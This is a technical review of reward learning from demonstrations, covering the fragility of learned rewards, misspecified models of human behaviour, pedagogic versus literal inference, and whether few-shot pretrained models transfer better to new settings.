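Researchers should check that a learned reward can train a new policy in its original environment before they use it in a different one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) note that researchers mostly judge a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. They found that some rewards fail to train a second policy from scratch, which they call a relearning failure. Its severity depended on the design of the reward model and on which behaviour the training data contained.

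This can happen because a reward and policy that are trained together correct each other. Suppose the robot spins in circles early on, and training lowers the reward for spinning. Once the policy stops spinning, later updates may raise that reward again without anyone noticing. The existing policy is unlikely to start spinning again, but a new policy trained on the same reward may learn to spin.

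McKinney and colleagues studied rewards learned from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour rather than from demonstrations, but Szot and colleagues' results show similar failures with demonstrations. In the task with four paths, an older IRL method called guided cost learning trained a policy that reached the goal almost exactly. A new policy trained on the same reward, from the same starting points, ended at a squared distance of 2.07 from the goal. With the obstacle present, retraining raised BC-IRL's distance from 0.08 to 0.62, even with the same starting points. A poor result in a new environment may therefore come from retraining rather than from the change of environment.

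The failure can be avoided. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed rewards for simulated traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in all three. In the glucose task, though, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same length of time as during the repair, which limits how far anyone can safely optimise such a reward.

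Learned reward models can rely on the wrong cues, just as policies can. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models to predict the true reward in grid worlds and Atari games, which should be easier than inferring it from demonstrations. The models often relied on features that merely accompanied the reward. Adding a second goal block to a grid world distorted one model's outputs, yet the model still produced a good policy. The paper attributes this to luck and describes another change to the environment that would cause the agent to earn no true reward.

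### Borrowing a prior from related tasks

If demonstrations of one task are scarce, a learner may be able to take its assumptions from other tasks. Meta-learning does this by training on many tasks so that the learner can pick up a new one quickly. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kelvin Xu and colleagues applied it to rewards. The prior is a set of starting weights for a reward network. Their method tries to find weights that need only a small adjustment, based on a few demonstrations, to give a good reward for a new task.

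The new tasks had different goals from the training tasks but shared structure with them. Toyer and colleagues note that work of this kind generally assumes that the two sets of tasks take place in similar settings. It is therefore unclear what happens when the prior learned from the training tasks is false. If every training task ended at the right-hand end of a corridor, a learner with that prior might well adopt "go right" more quickly and more firmly than one with no prior.

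Liu and Zhang (2026) make a more recent comparison in *Generalize and Guide*. Their learner gets between 2 and 25 demonstrations of a target task and about 200 of each of several related tasks, but can practice only the target task. The nine target tasks include navigating a maze, stacking blocks and locking a door with a robot arm. In most of the arm tasks, the positions of the object, table and arm vary between attempts, and unrelated objects get in the way.

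Their method combines two signals:

R(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)].

The first, d, comes from a classifier that takes a demonstration of a task and estimates whether a step belongs to expert behaviour in that task. It learns from all the tasks, so it can pick up what competent behaviour has in common across them. The second, p, estimates the number of steps to the nearest expert state, and the robot gets a bonus for moving closer to one. Over a run, the bonuses add up to λ times the difference between the first and last values of p, so the robot can't increase the total by going back and forth. The bonus addresses the lack of guidance that Szot and colleagues found in the X-shaped reward.

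The method succeeded in 81% of attempts on average. The best cloning method, which also learned from the related tasks, succeeded in 41%, and GAIL in 36%. A version of AIRL trained on all the tasks succeeded in 26%, compared with 37% for plain cloning, although AIRL's policy started from a cloned one. A meta-learning method for rewards succeeded in 11%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the amount of practice it needs. They conclude that with so few demonstrations and so much variation, inferring a reliable reward is harder than learning a policy directly.

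These results mostly measure sample efficiency, because the target demonstrations and the tests come from the same range of variation, and a few demonstrations cover very little of it. The prior mattered most when demonstrations were scarce. On five of the tasks, the new method averaged 74% with few demonstrations, while three methods without its classifier averaged 32%. With 200 demonstrations, the figures were 85% and 70%, although one of the three had an easier version of the tasks.

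The method did learn new tasks with the robot arm, since none of the target tasks appeared in the related data, but they all came from the same benchmark and used the same arm. Liu and Zhang did not test tasks outside that family, and they list the need for related demonstrations from the same domain and agent as a limitation. For block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks in the prior from two to four improved performance, but increasing it from four to eight did not. In MAGICAL, sharing a network between tasks even lowered the scores for new colours, perhaps because the policy used colour to tell which task it was doing.

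The reward is not portable either. It changes along with the policy during training, and Liu and Zhang say it cannot train a new policy from scratch. The method uses a reward to reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but gives up portability, the main advantage that Russell and Ng claimed for rewards.

### Varying the demonstrations and the shift together

To test for a trade-off, an experiment has to vary both the number of demonstrations and the distance from the training situation. Hoshino and colleagues varied the number only where nothing else changed. Toyer and colleagues varied the shift but always used ten demonstrations. Liu and Zhang varied the number within one range of conditions. Szot and colleagues varied both for the robot arm, in an appendix, with these success rates:

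| Demonstrations | BC-IRL, original cube | BC-IRL, 40 cm | BC-IRL, 55 cm | AIRL, original cube | AIRL, 40 cm | AIRL, 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 100% | 69% | 97% | 84% | 42% |
| 25 | 99% | 99% | 56% | 95% | 84% | 48% |
| 50 | 96% | 91% | 70% | 96% | 88% | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 76% | 96% | 93% | 38% |

Both algorithms did almost as well in the original cube with 5 demonstrations as with 100, so each column for a larger cube roughly measures effective robustness. With fewer demonstrations, AIRL's success in the 40-centimetre cube fell from 93% to 84%, a loss that did not appear in the original cube. BC-IRL had no such loss. In the largest cube, neither algorithm followed a clear trend. BC-IRL's results there varied by 12 to 19 percentage points between runs, and each average came from only three runs, so a drop from 76% to 69% is weak evidence of a real decline.

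The choice of algorithm affected performance much more than the number of demonstrations did. With five demonstrations, BC-IRL did far better in the largest cube than AIRL did with 100. This is evidence that using fewer demonstrations does not necessarily make a learned reward less reliable.

The test is too easy, though, to show which algorithm needs fewer demonstrations, because five were enough for both. It also leaves out behaviour cloning. The shift is mild in an important respect, because the robot always has to move its hand to the target, whatever the size of the cube. No other goal could therefore have fitted the demonstrations equally well.

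## What happens when a method saves examples by assuming more about people?

IRL always relies on an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that outside very narrow tasks the model will always be partly false, because a complete model would answer many of the main questions in psychology and decision science. A stronger model lets the learner conclude more from each demonstration, so strengthening the model is one way to reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

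### How much one action reveals

The usual model treats people as noisily rational, much like the slightly random expert in the work on reward ambiguity. A person in state s takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the action's value and β measures how reliably people choose well. If β is 0, they choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the best action.

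Suppose the red door has moved to the left-hand end of the corridor, and walking towards one's goal is worth one point more than walking away from it. A person with β = 1 walks towards their goal 73% of the time, with β = 3 about 95%, and with β = 5 over 99%. A walk to the left is e^β times more likely if the goal is the door than if it is the right-hand end. A learner that initially gives the door a 10% probability of being the goal needs to observe five walks to the left to raise that above 90% if it assumes β = 1, two if it assumes β = 3, and one if it assumes β = 5.

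The saving is real only if people are as reliable as the learner assumes. If the true β is 1, 27% of walks go the wrong way. After one such walk, a learner that started with even odds will be over 99% sure of the wrong goal if it assumes β = 5, and 73% sure if it assumes β = 1. More walks would correct both learners, since most people still head for their goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that with unlimited data, a learner with the wrong β can still rank all policies correctly in the original environment. A wrong β therefore does the most harm when demonstrations are scarce, which is also when designers are most tempted to assume a high one.

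Researchers still use this model, sometimes in looser forms. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own β, because a person may attend closely to one aspect of a task and neglect another. Demonstrations are then weaker evidence about the neglected features.

### People who act and people who teach

People may behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish two kinds of person and two kinds of robot. A literal human pursues the goal directly, and a literal robot interprets behaviour on that assumption. A pedagogic human chooses actions that would teach a literal robot the goal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is teaching in this way.

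In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

The robot sees somebody take the pavement. If it starts with even odds, a literal robot concludes that grass is forbidden with a probability of two thirds, because a literal human would take the pavement half the time even if grass were fine. It needs five such walks to pass 95%, while a pedagogic robot is certain after one. However, if grass is fine and the person is literal, the first walk has an even chance of making the pedagogic robot wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

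The table gives the average squared error in each robot's estimate of the probability that grass is allowed, after one walk. Lower is better.

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 0 | 0.250 |
| Literal robot | 0.056 | 0.167 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs always come in this order, whatever the task, as long as the human and the robot share the same payoff. If H₀ and R₀ are the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ are the pedagogic ones, and U is the payoff, then

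U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with the same human.
2. H₁ is by definition at least as good a partner for R₀ as H₀ is, since teaching is meant to help the literal robot.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with that human.

The human does not have to teach perfectly. The second step only requires that attempts to teach do not make matters worse.

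The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but it isn't the better choice for every group of people. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average error if more than 60% of people are teaching.

### When real people try to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points a step, so there were eight possible rewards. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. People in the second group often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show that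 those tiles were safe.

As the theory predicts, a pedagogic robot watching literal people inferred the reward significantly less accurately than a literal robot watching people who were trying to teach. But when people were trying to teach, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot. That difference was not statistically significant, so the literal robot may not actually be better with teachers. Still, the pedagogic robot did not show its expected advantage, even though Milli and Dragan used a leading model of teaching with settings chosen to match these demonstrations.

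One reason may be that people vary. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They found the same drop when each simulated person switched between literal and pedagogic actions at a rate estimated from a real participant. But a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more.

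Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people by mixing the two models. The mixture predicted the demonstrations much better but did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan also prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can be a worse basis for inference.

Their proof uses nine observations of people who have goal A or goal B and can take one of three actions. Of the three people with goal A, two take the first action and one takes the second. Of the six with goal B, two take the second and four take the third. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another swaps the two frequencies for goal B, which makes the recorded behaviour a quarter as probable. Only the second action leaves any doubt about the goal. In those three cases, the accurate model gives each goal a probability of 50%, so it assigns the three true goals a joint probability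 of 0.125. The inaccurate model gives B a probability of 2/3, so its joint probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148. This is higher because the model's error cancels out an error in the robot's prior, which gives the two goals equal probability even though B is twice as common as A in the data.

### What a correct model of people can add

Pedagogic inference can make robots much better partners when its model of the person is right. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, simulated a person and a robot cooking together, where only the person knows the recipe. In one example, the robot first believes the person wants salad, but they want soup. The person waits instead of chopping spinach. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe fails to work out the right one. A robot that expects to be taught reasons that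 someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup.

The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal when there were four possible recipes.

| Human's reliability | Standard IRL | Teaching human and robot that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These results are consistent with Milli and Dragan's. Fisac and colleagues found that a matched pedagogic pair did better than a matched literal pair, and Milli and Dragan's ranking puts the two in the same order. Fisac and colleagues did not test a robot that assumes the person is teaching when they aren't. The small gain at β = 1 also suggests that this assumption helps little when people act too erratically to teach.

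Modelling people's biases can have a similar benefit. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give the example of a driver who may prefer high or low speed. A driver who plans well behaves the same way in either case. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they prefer high speed and stays in lane if they prefer low speed, so a robot that knows the driver is short-sighted can infer which they prefer.

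Chan and colleagues simulated people with several kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. For every bias except one based on loss aversion, there was some strength at which a robot with the correct model learned more from 30 recorded steps than it could from the same number of steps by a perfectly rational person. When the robot treated a systematically biased person as noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. A robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. This is some evidence that a richer model of people can be both more efficient and more robust than the usual one, but the people were simulated and the experimenters knew their biases.

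### How far a small error can spread

No model of people will be perfect, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the learner's model in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

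The construction puts a narrow spike of probability around each recorded action, but only for people with a particular goal. If the spikes are narrow enough, they contain little probability in total, so a model that leaves them out is still nearly right. But the recorded actions fall exactly on the spikes, which makes them strong evidence for that goal, and a learner using that model misses this evidence. Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to have biases centred on exactly the actions that somebody happened to record.

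They also prove a more hopeful result for smoother behaviour:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The model error is the average divergence between the real and assumed action probabilities in the states that the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the fit to the demonstrations worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Cutting the model error to a quarter halves the bound on the distance between the true and inferred rewards. The result requires that once a person starts to prefer something, raising its reward further never makes them turn away from it. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this natural-sounding condition fails.

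Their experiments were consistent with the hopeful result. They varied the strength of simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They also recorded ten people playing a version of the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards a policy cloned from these people. But each task had only one unknown number to infer, and the theory assumes that the demonstrations single out one reward.

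Skalse and Abate (2022) are more pessimistic. They prove that a learner that assumes perfect rationality is not guaranteed to find the right optimal policies if its model is misspecified in any way. A learner that assumes noisy rationality finds the right optimal policies in the original environment for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. But none of the standard models guarantees this if the learner has the wrong discount factor or dynamics.

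Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then asked how large the error could be. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. Even a slightly wrong discount can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated.

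Potential shaping explains why. A shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves behaviour unchanged only if γ is the person's own discount. If the person's discount is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99, a term that has no effect under one discount leaves a residue of 0.01 × Φ(s′) under the other. With a potential of 1,000, the residue is 10 points, enough to outweigh a true reward of 1. The error comes from extreme rewards, as it did with the slightly altered dynamics in Skalse and colleagues' earlier theorem, so limiting the size of rewards should help. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards might avoid the problem, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

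The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the parameters of the rewards. Skalse and Abate object that two very small rewards with opposite signs are close by this measure, although they rank all policies in opposite order. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case, which may be rare. For example, a false discount improved the learned policy in Xu and colleagues' experiments with planning horizons. Together, these results suggest that better models of people will usually give better rewards, but that a small modelling error does not guarantee a small reward error.

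### Inferring goals and biases together

A designer who does not want to assume a model of people could ask the learner to infer their goals and their biases at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward into a policy:

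π = p(R).

Any reward fits any policy if we can choose the planner freely. The people in the corridor may want to reach the red door and plan well, want to avoid it and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and walk there by habit. Watching them in more environments would not help, because we can extend each explanation to cover whatever they do next.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and their argument runs as follows:

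1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a useless explanation. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person would do anyway. Both are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner minimise what it used to maximise, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. A person's true reward and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

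They also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

This last step is open to challenge. An explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people's actual goals and biases generate their actions, the useless explanations might be slightly longer, because they are built from the finished policy. The same trick works in physics, where the initial conditions could be empty and the laws could list every event, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. But a physicist who only wants to predict events does not need to separate laws from initial conditions correctly, whereas a robot meant to help someone must identify which part of their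 behaviour comes from their goals. The challenge also does not address the reversed reward.

Another reply is that people talk about their goals. Somebody who says "I should be exercising" while watching television gives evidence that watching is a lapse. To use this evidence, the learner has to assume that such remarks are usually sincere and refer to what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot establish them. They suggest that a few of them might be enough to solve the problem.

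*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found in simulations that learning how the demonstrator planned led to better rewards overall than assuming either perfect or noisy rationality. Assuming perfect rationality still did better in some cases where the demonstrator made no random errors, perhaps because where such a person ends up reveals the goal. Hong and colleagues report that the paper also found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge. These results suggest that dropping assumptions about people makes a learner harder to mislead but gives it less information to learn from.

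### When the people change

Milli and Dragan's results are evidence of a trade-off between efficiency and robustness to a wrong model of people, not between efficiency and transfer. Their robots faced no new dynamics or goals and were scored on the accuracy of the inferred reward, so a false assumption about people lowered the score directly.

A robot that has inferred a reward and only plans with it no longer uses its model of people. A false model can therefore do harm in a new setting only if it led the robot to infer the wrong reward. For example, a robot whose inferred reward wrongly treats grass as forbidden behaves correctly until the pavement is closed and it needs to cross the grass. But the reward was wrong from the start, and a designer who knew the true reward could have found the error in the original park.

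The trade-off also affects transfer when a model fits the people in one setting but not in another. Suppose an engineer develops the two robots with colleagues who are deliberately teaching, then uses them to learn from passers-by who are not. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot's error rises from 0 to 0.250 and the literal robot's from 0.056 to 0.167. The pedagogic robot, which needed fewer demonstrations, is more accurate with the colleagues but less accurate with the passers-by, and no test on the colleagues would have revealed this.

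The same people's biases can also change. A robot that accounts for how Lunar Lander players misjudge gravity can infer that they were aiming for the pad when they crashed short of it. If it kept making that correction after they had learned to land, it would infer that the pad was farther away than it is. Modelling a bias that people carry from one setting to the next would avoid this problem and could improve both efficiency and transfer.

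## Do pretrained models that need fewer examples hold up better in new settings?

A pretrained model gets many of its assumptions from general training on a large body of text or images, rather than from a designer. It can then learn a task such as sorting film reviews from a few dozen examples. If its assumptions also hold in other settings, it should both need fewer examples and transfer better. Researchers have tested this directly, but on tasks like sorting reviews, not on learning values.

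### Comparing models at the same accuracy

Liu and colleagues used 14 datasets covering three tasks, training each model on one dataset and testing it on others for the same task. In natural language inference, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In sentiment analysis, it judges whether a review is positive or negative. In extractive question answering, it finds the words in a passage that answer a question.

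They tried three ways to improve sample efficiency, using versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from before 2020. The first was prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns the task into filling a gap. For example, it might add "This movie is ___" to a review and train the model to predict the missing word, as in pretraining. Standard fine-tuning instead attaches a new output layer with random starting weights. The second way was to use a larger model, with up to 24 layers instead of 2, and the third was to pretrain on more text, up to a billion tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 10 million.

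Liu and colleagues used interpolation to compare models at equal in-distribution accuracy. Suppose a model scores 80% in distribution and 70% out of distribution with 100 examples, and 90% and 78% with 1,000. We would expect it to score about 74% out of distribution when it scores 85% in distribution, and we can compare that 74% with another model's out-of-distribution score at the same in-distribution accuracy. The table shows how each change affected robustness measured this way, averaged over the test datasets.

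| Change | Language inference | Sentiment analysis | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | Better with few examples | Better with few examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | About the same | Better | About the same |
| More pretraining text | Better | Better | About the same |

Larger models and more pretraining text improved sample efficiency on every task. Prompting improved it only when examples were scarce, and its efficiency and robustness advantages disappeared by about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. None of these changes made models less robust on average, which is evidence against a general trade-off between efficiency and robustness. However, each improved robustness only on some tasks or only with few examples.

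The averages also hide differences between datasets. Larger models were less robust when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. Both datasets contain film reviews, but an SST-2 example is a single sentence and an IMDb example is at least a paragraph. Liu and colleagues explain that larger models got better at judging sentences but no better at handling texts longer than any in their training. Their effective robustness fell because their accuracy rose on SST-2 but not on IMDb. If that is right, someone with a fixed number of examples would lose no accuracy on IMDb by choosing the larger model.

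### Fewer chances to learn a shortcut

Seeing fewer examples might help because it gives a model fewer chances to learn shortcuts. In one of the inference datasets, for example, the word "cat" happens to predict that two sentences contradict each other. A model that never sees the word during fine-tuning can't learn this shortcut.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that CLIP can classify pictures without any labelled examples of the task (zero-shot) and holds up better than ordinary classifiers on new sets of images. They pretrained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text, and it classifies each picture by checking which class name fits best. Ordinary classifiers are much less accurate on seven other sets of natural images than on ImageNet photographs, and zero-shot CLIP reduced this gap by up to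 75%.

Radford and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features, using all of ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the other sets fell slightly. When they trained the classifier on only 16 labelled photographs per class, it matched the ImageNet accuracy of zero-shot CLIP, which needed no labelled examples, but transferred less well to the other sets.

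Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, reported similar results for language. They compared over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and on 15 other question sets. Some models learned in context, from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. The best of these did about as well on the other sets as the best fine-tuned model, although it was more than 10 points behind on SQuAD. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT models on more examples, from 16 up to 1,024, effective robustness fell.

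However, models with a new output layer were no more robust after a few examples than after the whole training set. Few-shot models did better only when they answered by predicting text, as they had in pretraining. This suggests that robustness depends on how much of its pretrained knowledge a model keeps, and that using few examples helps mainly by preserving that knowledge.

*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation by fine-tuning RoBERTa separately on 1,000 reviews from each of five sentiment datasets and testing every model on all five. On the datasets they were trained on, prompt-based models averaged 91.6% accuracy and models with a new output layer averaged 91.3%. On the other datasets, the averages were 89.2% and 86.7%. The paper reports a gain of 2 points, but its averages include the in-distribution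 tests. Prompting even helped models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, raising accuracy from 87.6% to 89.4%.

Prompting also needed fewer examples and made models harder to fool with misspellings and synonyms. Two further experiments on such attacks suggest why. Removing most of the randomly initialised weights from the new output layer made models more robust, and prompting lost its advantage when Raman and colleagues started from a RoBERTa with no pretraining. Their results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues in one respect, because prompting still helped at 1,000 sentiment examples, long after it had stopped helping BERT.

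Pretraining makes a model robust only to the kinds of data it covered. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on handwritten digits, worse than a simple classifier that works directly on the pixels, and Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in its pretraining data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that zero-shot models pretrained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not robust at all. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP had an advantage on natural distribution shifts but not on artificially corrupted images.

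### How fine-tuning can distort useful features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically how a model can lose what it learned in pretraining. It compares ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained features and trains only the final layer, or head.

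Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The model's head is a weight v that multiplies this feature. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

Linear probing changes only v and arrives at v = 1, which gives the correct answer for every input. Fine-tuning, starting from v = 0, adjusts v and b₁ together until vb₁ = 1. It doesn't change b₂, because b₂ has no effect on the training examples, where x₂ is 0. If training takes very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so b₁ ends at about 1.27 and v at about 0.79. The model then predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂. It makes no errors on the training distribution, but its answer is 21% too low when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is not.

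More examples with x₂ = 0 would not correct this. Starting from a better head would. If linear probing first sets v to 1, fine-tuning has no error to reduce and leaves the feature intact. Kumar and colleagues tried this two-step method on image datasets with ten distribution shifts, with these average accuracies:

| Method | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
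| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing transferred better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were two test sets designed to closely reproduce the original data. The training sets had between 20,000 and over a million images, so overfitting to a small sample probably doesn't explain the gap. Stopping training early didn't close it, even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data to choose when to stop.

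Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which linear probing could beat fine-tuning in distribution when there were very few examples, but fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. Freezing the features, as linear probing does, can therefore save examples and improve transfer when data are scarcest, as long as the features are good. With weaker features, they found that fine-tuning could transfer better. This may be why *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported the opposite result, with out-of-distribution robustness of 61% for linear probing and 73% for full fine-tuning.

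### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on images mostly fits the older pattern. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 68% to 81%, but lowered it from 78% to 66% on artistic renditions and from 48% to 45% on sketches. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models raised accuracy to 75% on renditions and 52% on sketches, with no loss on ImageNet. *Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters* (2026) kept CLIP frozen and adapted it with a few examples per class. Average accuracy across ImageNet and four shifted versions rose from 59.1% to 63.1%.

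The supposed advantage of in-context learning is less well supported for language models. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) objected that most comparisons had used much larger models for in-context learning than for fine-tuning. They used the same models and the same 16 examples for both methods, then tested on sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning. With examples from one inference dataset, fine-tuning scored 12 points higher on this test for a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and the two methods were about level at 30 billion. More fine-tuning examples improved the out-of-distribution accuracy of larger models. This is compatible with Awadalla and colleagues' findings, because accuracy in new settings can rise while effective robustness falls.

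Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 models artificial languages that could not have appeared in their pretraining data. The models had to tell grammatical strings from strings with one error. With the same examples, fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning on the original language, but the two did equally well once some grammar rules had changed. Fine-tuning was more sample-efficient here, and its extra accuracy did not transfer. But this is an odd test of transfer, because learning one grammar well is no grounds for accepting strings from another.

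The kind of novelty also matters. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and asked questions that required it to reverse or combine them. When the facts described fictional celebrities, the fine-tuned model almost never managed the reversals, while the model with the facts in its prompt was nearly perfect. The advantage of in-context learning was smaller on other tests, and minimal for categories about which the data gave only one fact. When Lampinen and colleagues added a model's inferences from the training facts to the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning often beat in-context learning, without any new information from people.

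In-context learning can also depend on shortcuts. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studied models trained with labelled examples in their prompts. When those examples always resembled the question, the models tended to copy answers and did worse on questions with no close match. Models trained with random examples gained little from relevant ones later. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

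Newer results on model size are as mixed as those of Liu and colleagues. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that larger search models were steadily more robust out of distribution. *FLUKE* (2025) altered the wording of maths problems and found that Llama models with 70 billion parameters were much less sensitive to changes in spelling and grammar than those with 8 billion. Negation remained difficult, with a failure measure of 22% at 8 billion parameters and 18% at 405 billion.

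More pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on Anthropic-HH, a dataset about helpful and harmless conversation. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and also did worse on unrelated reasoning tests. The researchers found that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to later changes. They did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter model.

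### From sorting reviews to learning values

These experiments support the conclusion that a model can need few examples and still transfer well if it learned true assumptions in pretraining and keeps them through the new training. This should also apply to learning values. Human writing contains a great deal about what people want, so a few demonstrations might only have to pick out values that a language model can already represent.

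These tests are easier than learning values, though, because the right rule stays the same across settings and thousands of labels make it fairly clear. An enthusiastic review is positive on both IMDb and Amazon. Demonstrations often leave the goal open. A pretrained robot in the corridor might guess that people care more about doors than about the right-hand end, and in most buildings it would be correct. But if the person it is learning from has unusual wishes, the same assumption will lead it away from what they want, and a handful of demonstrations may be too few to correct it.

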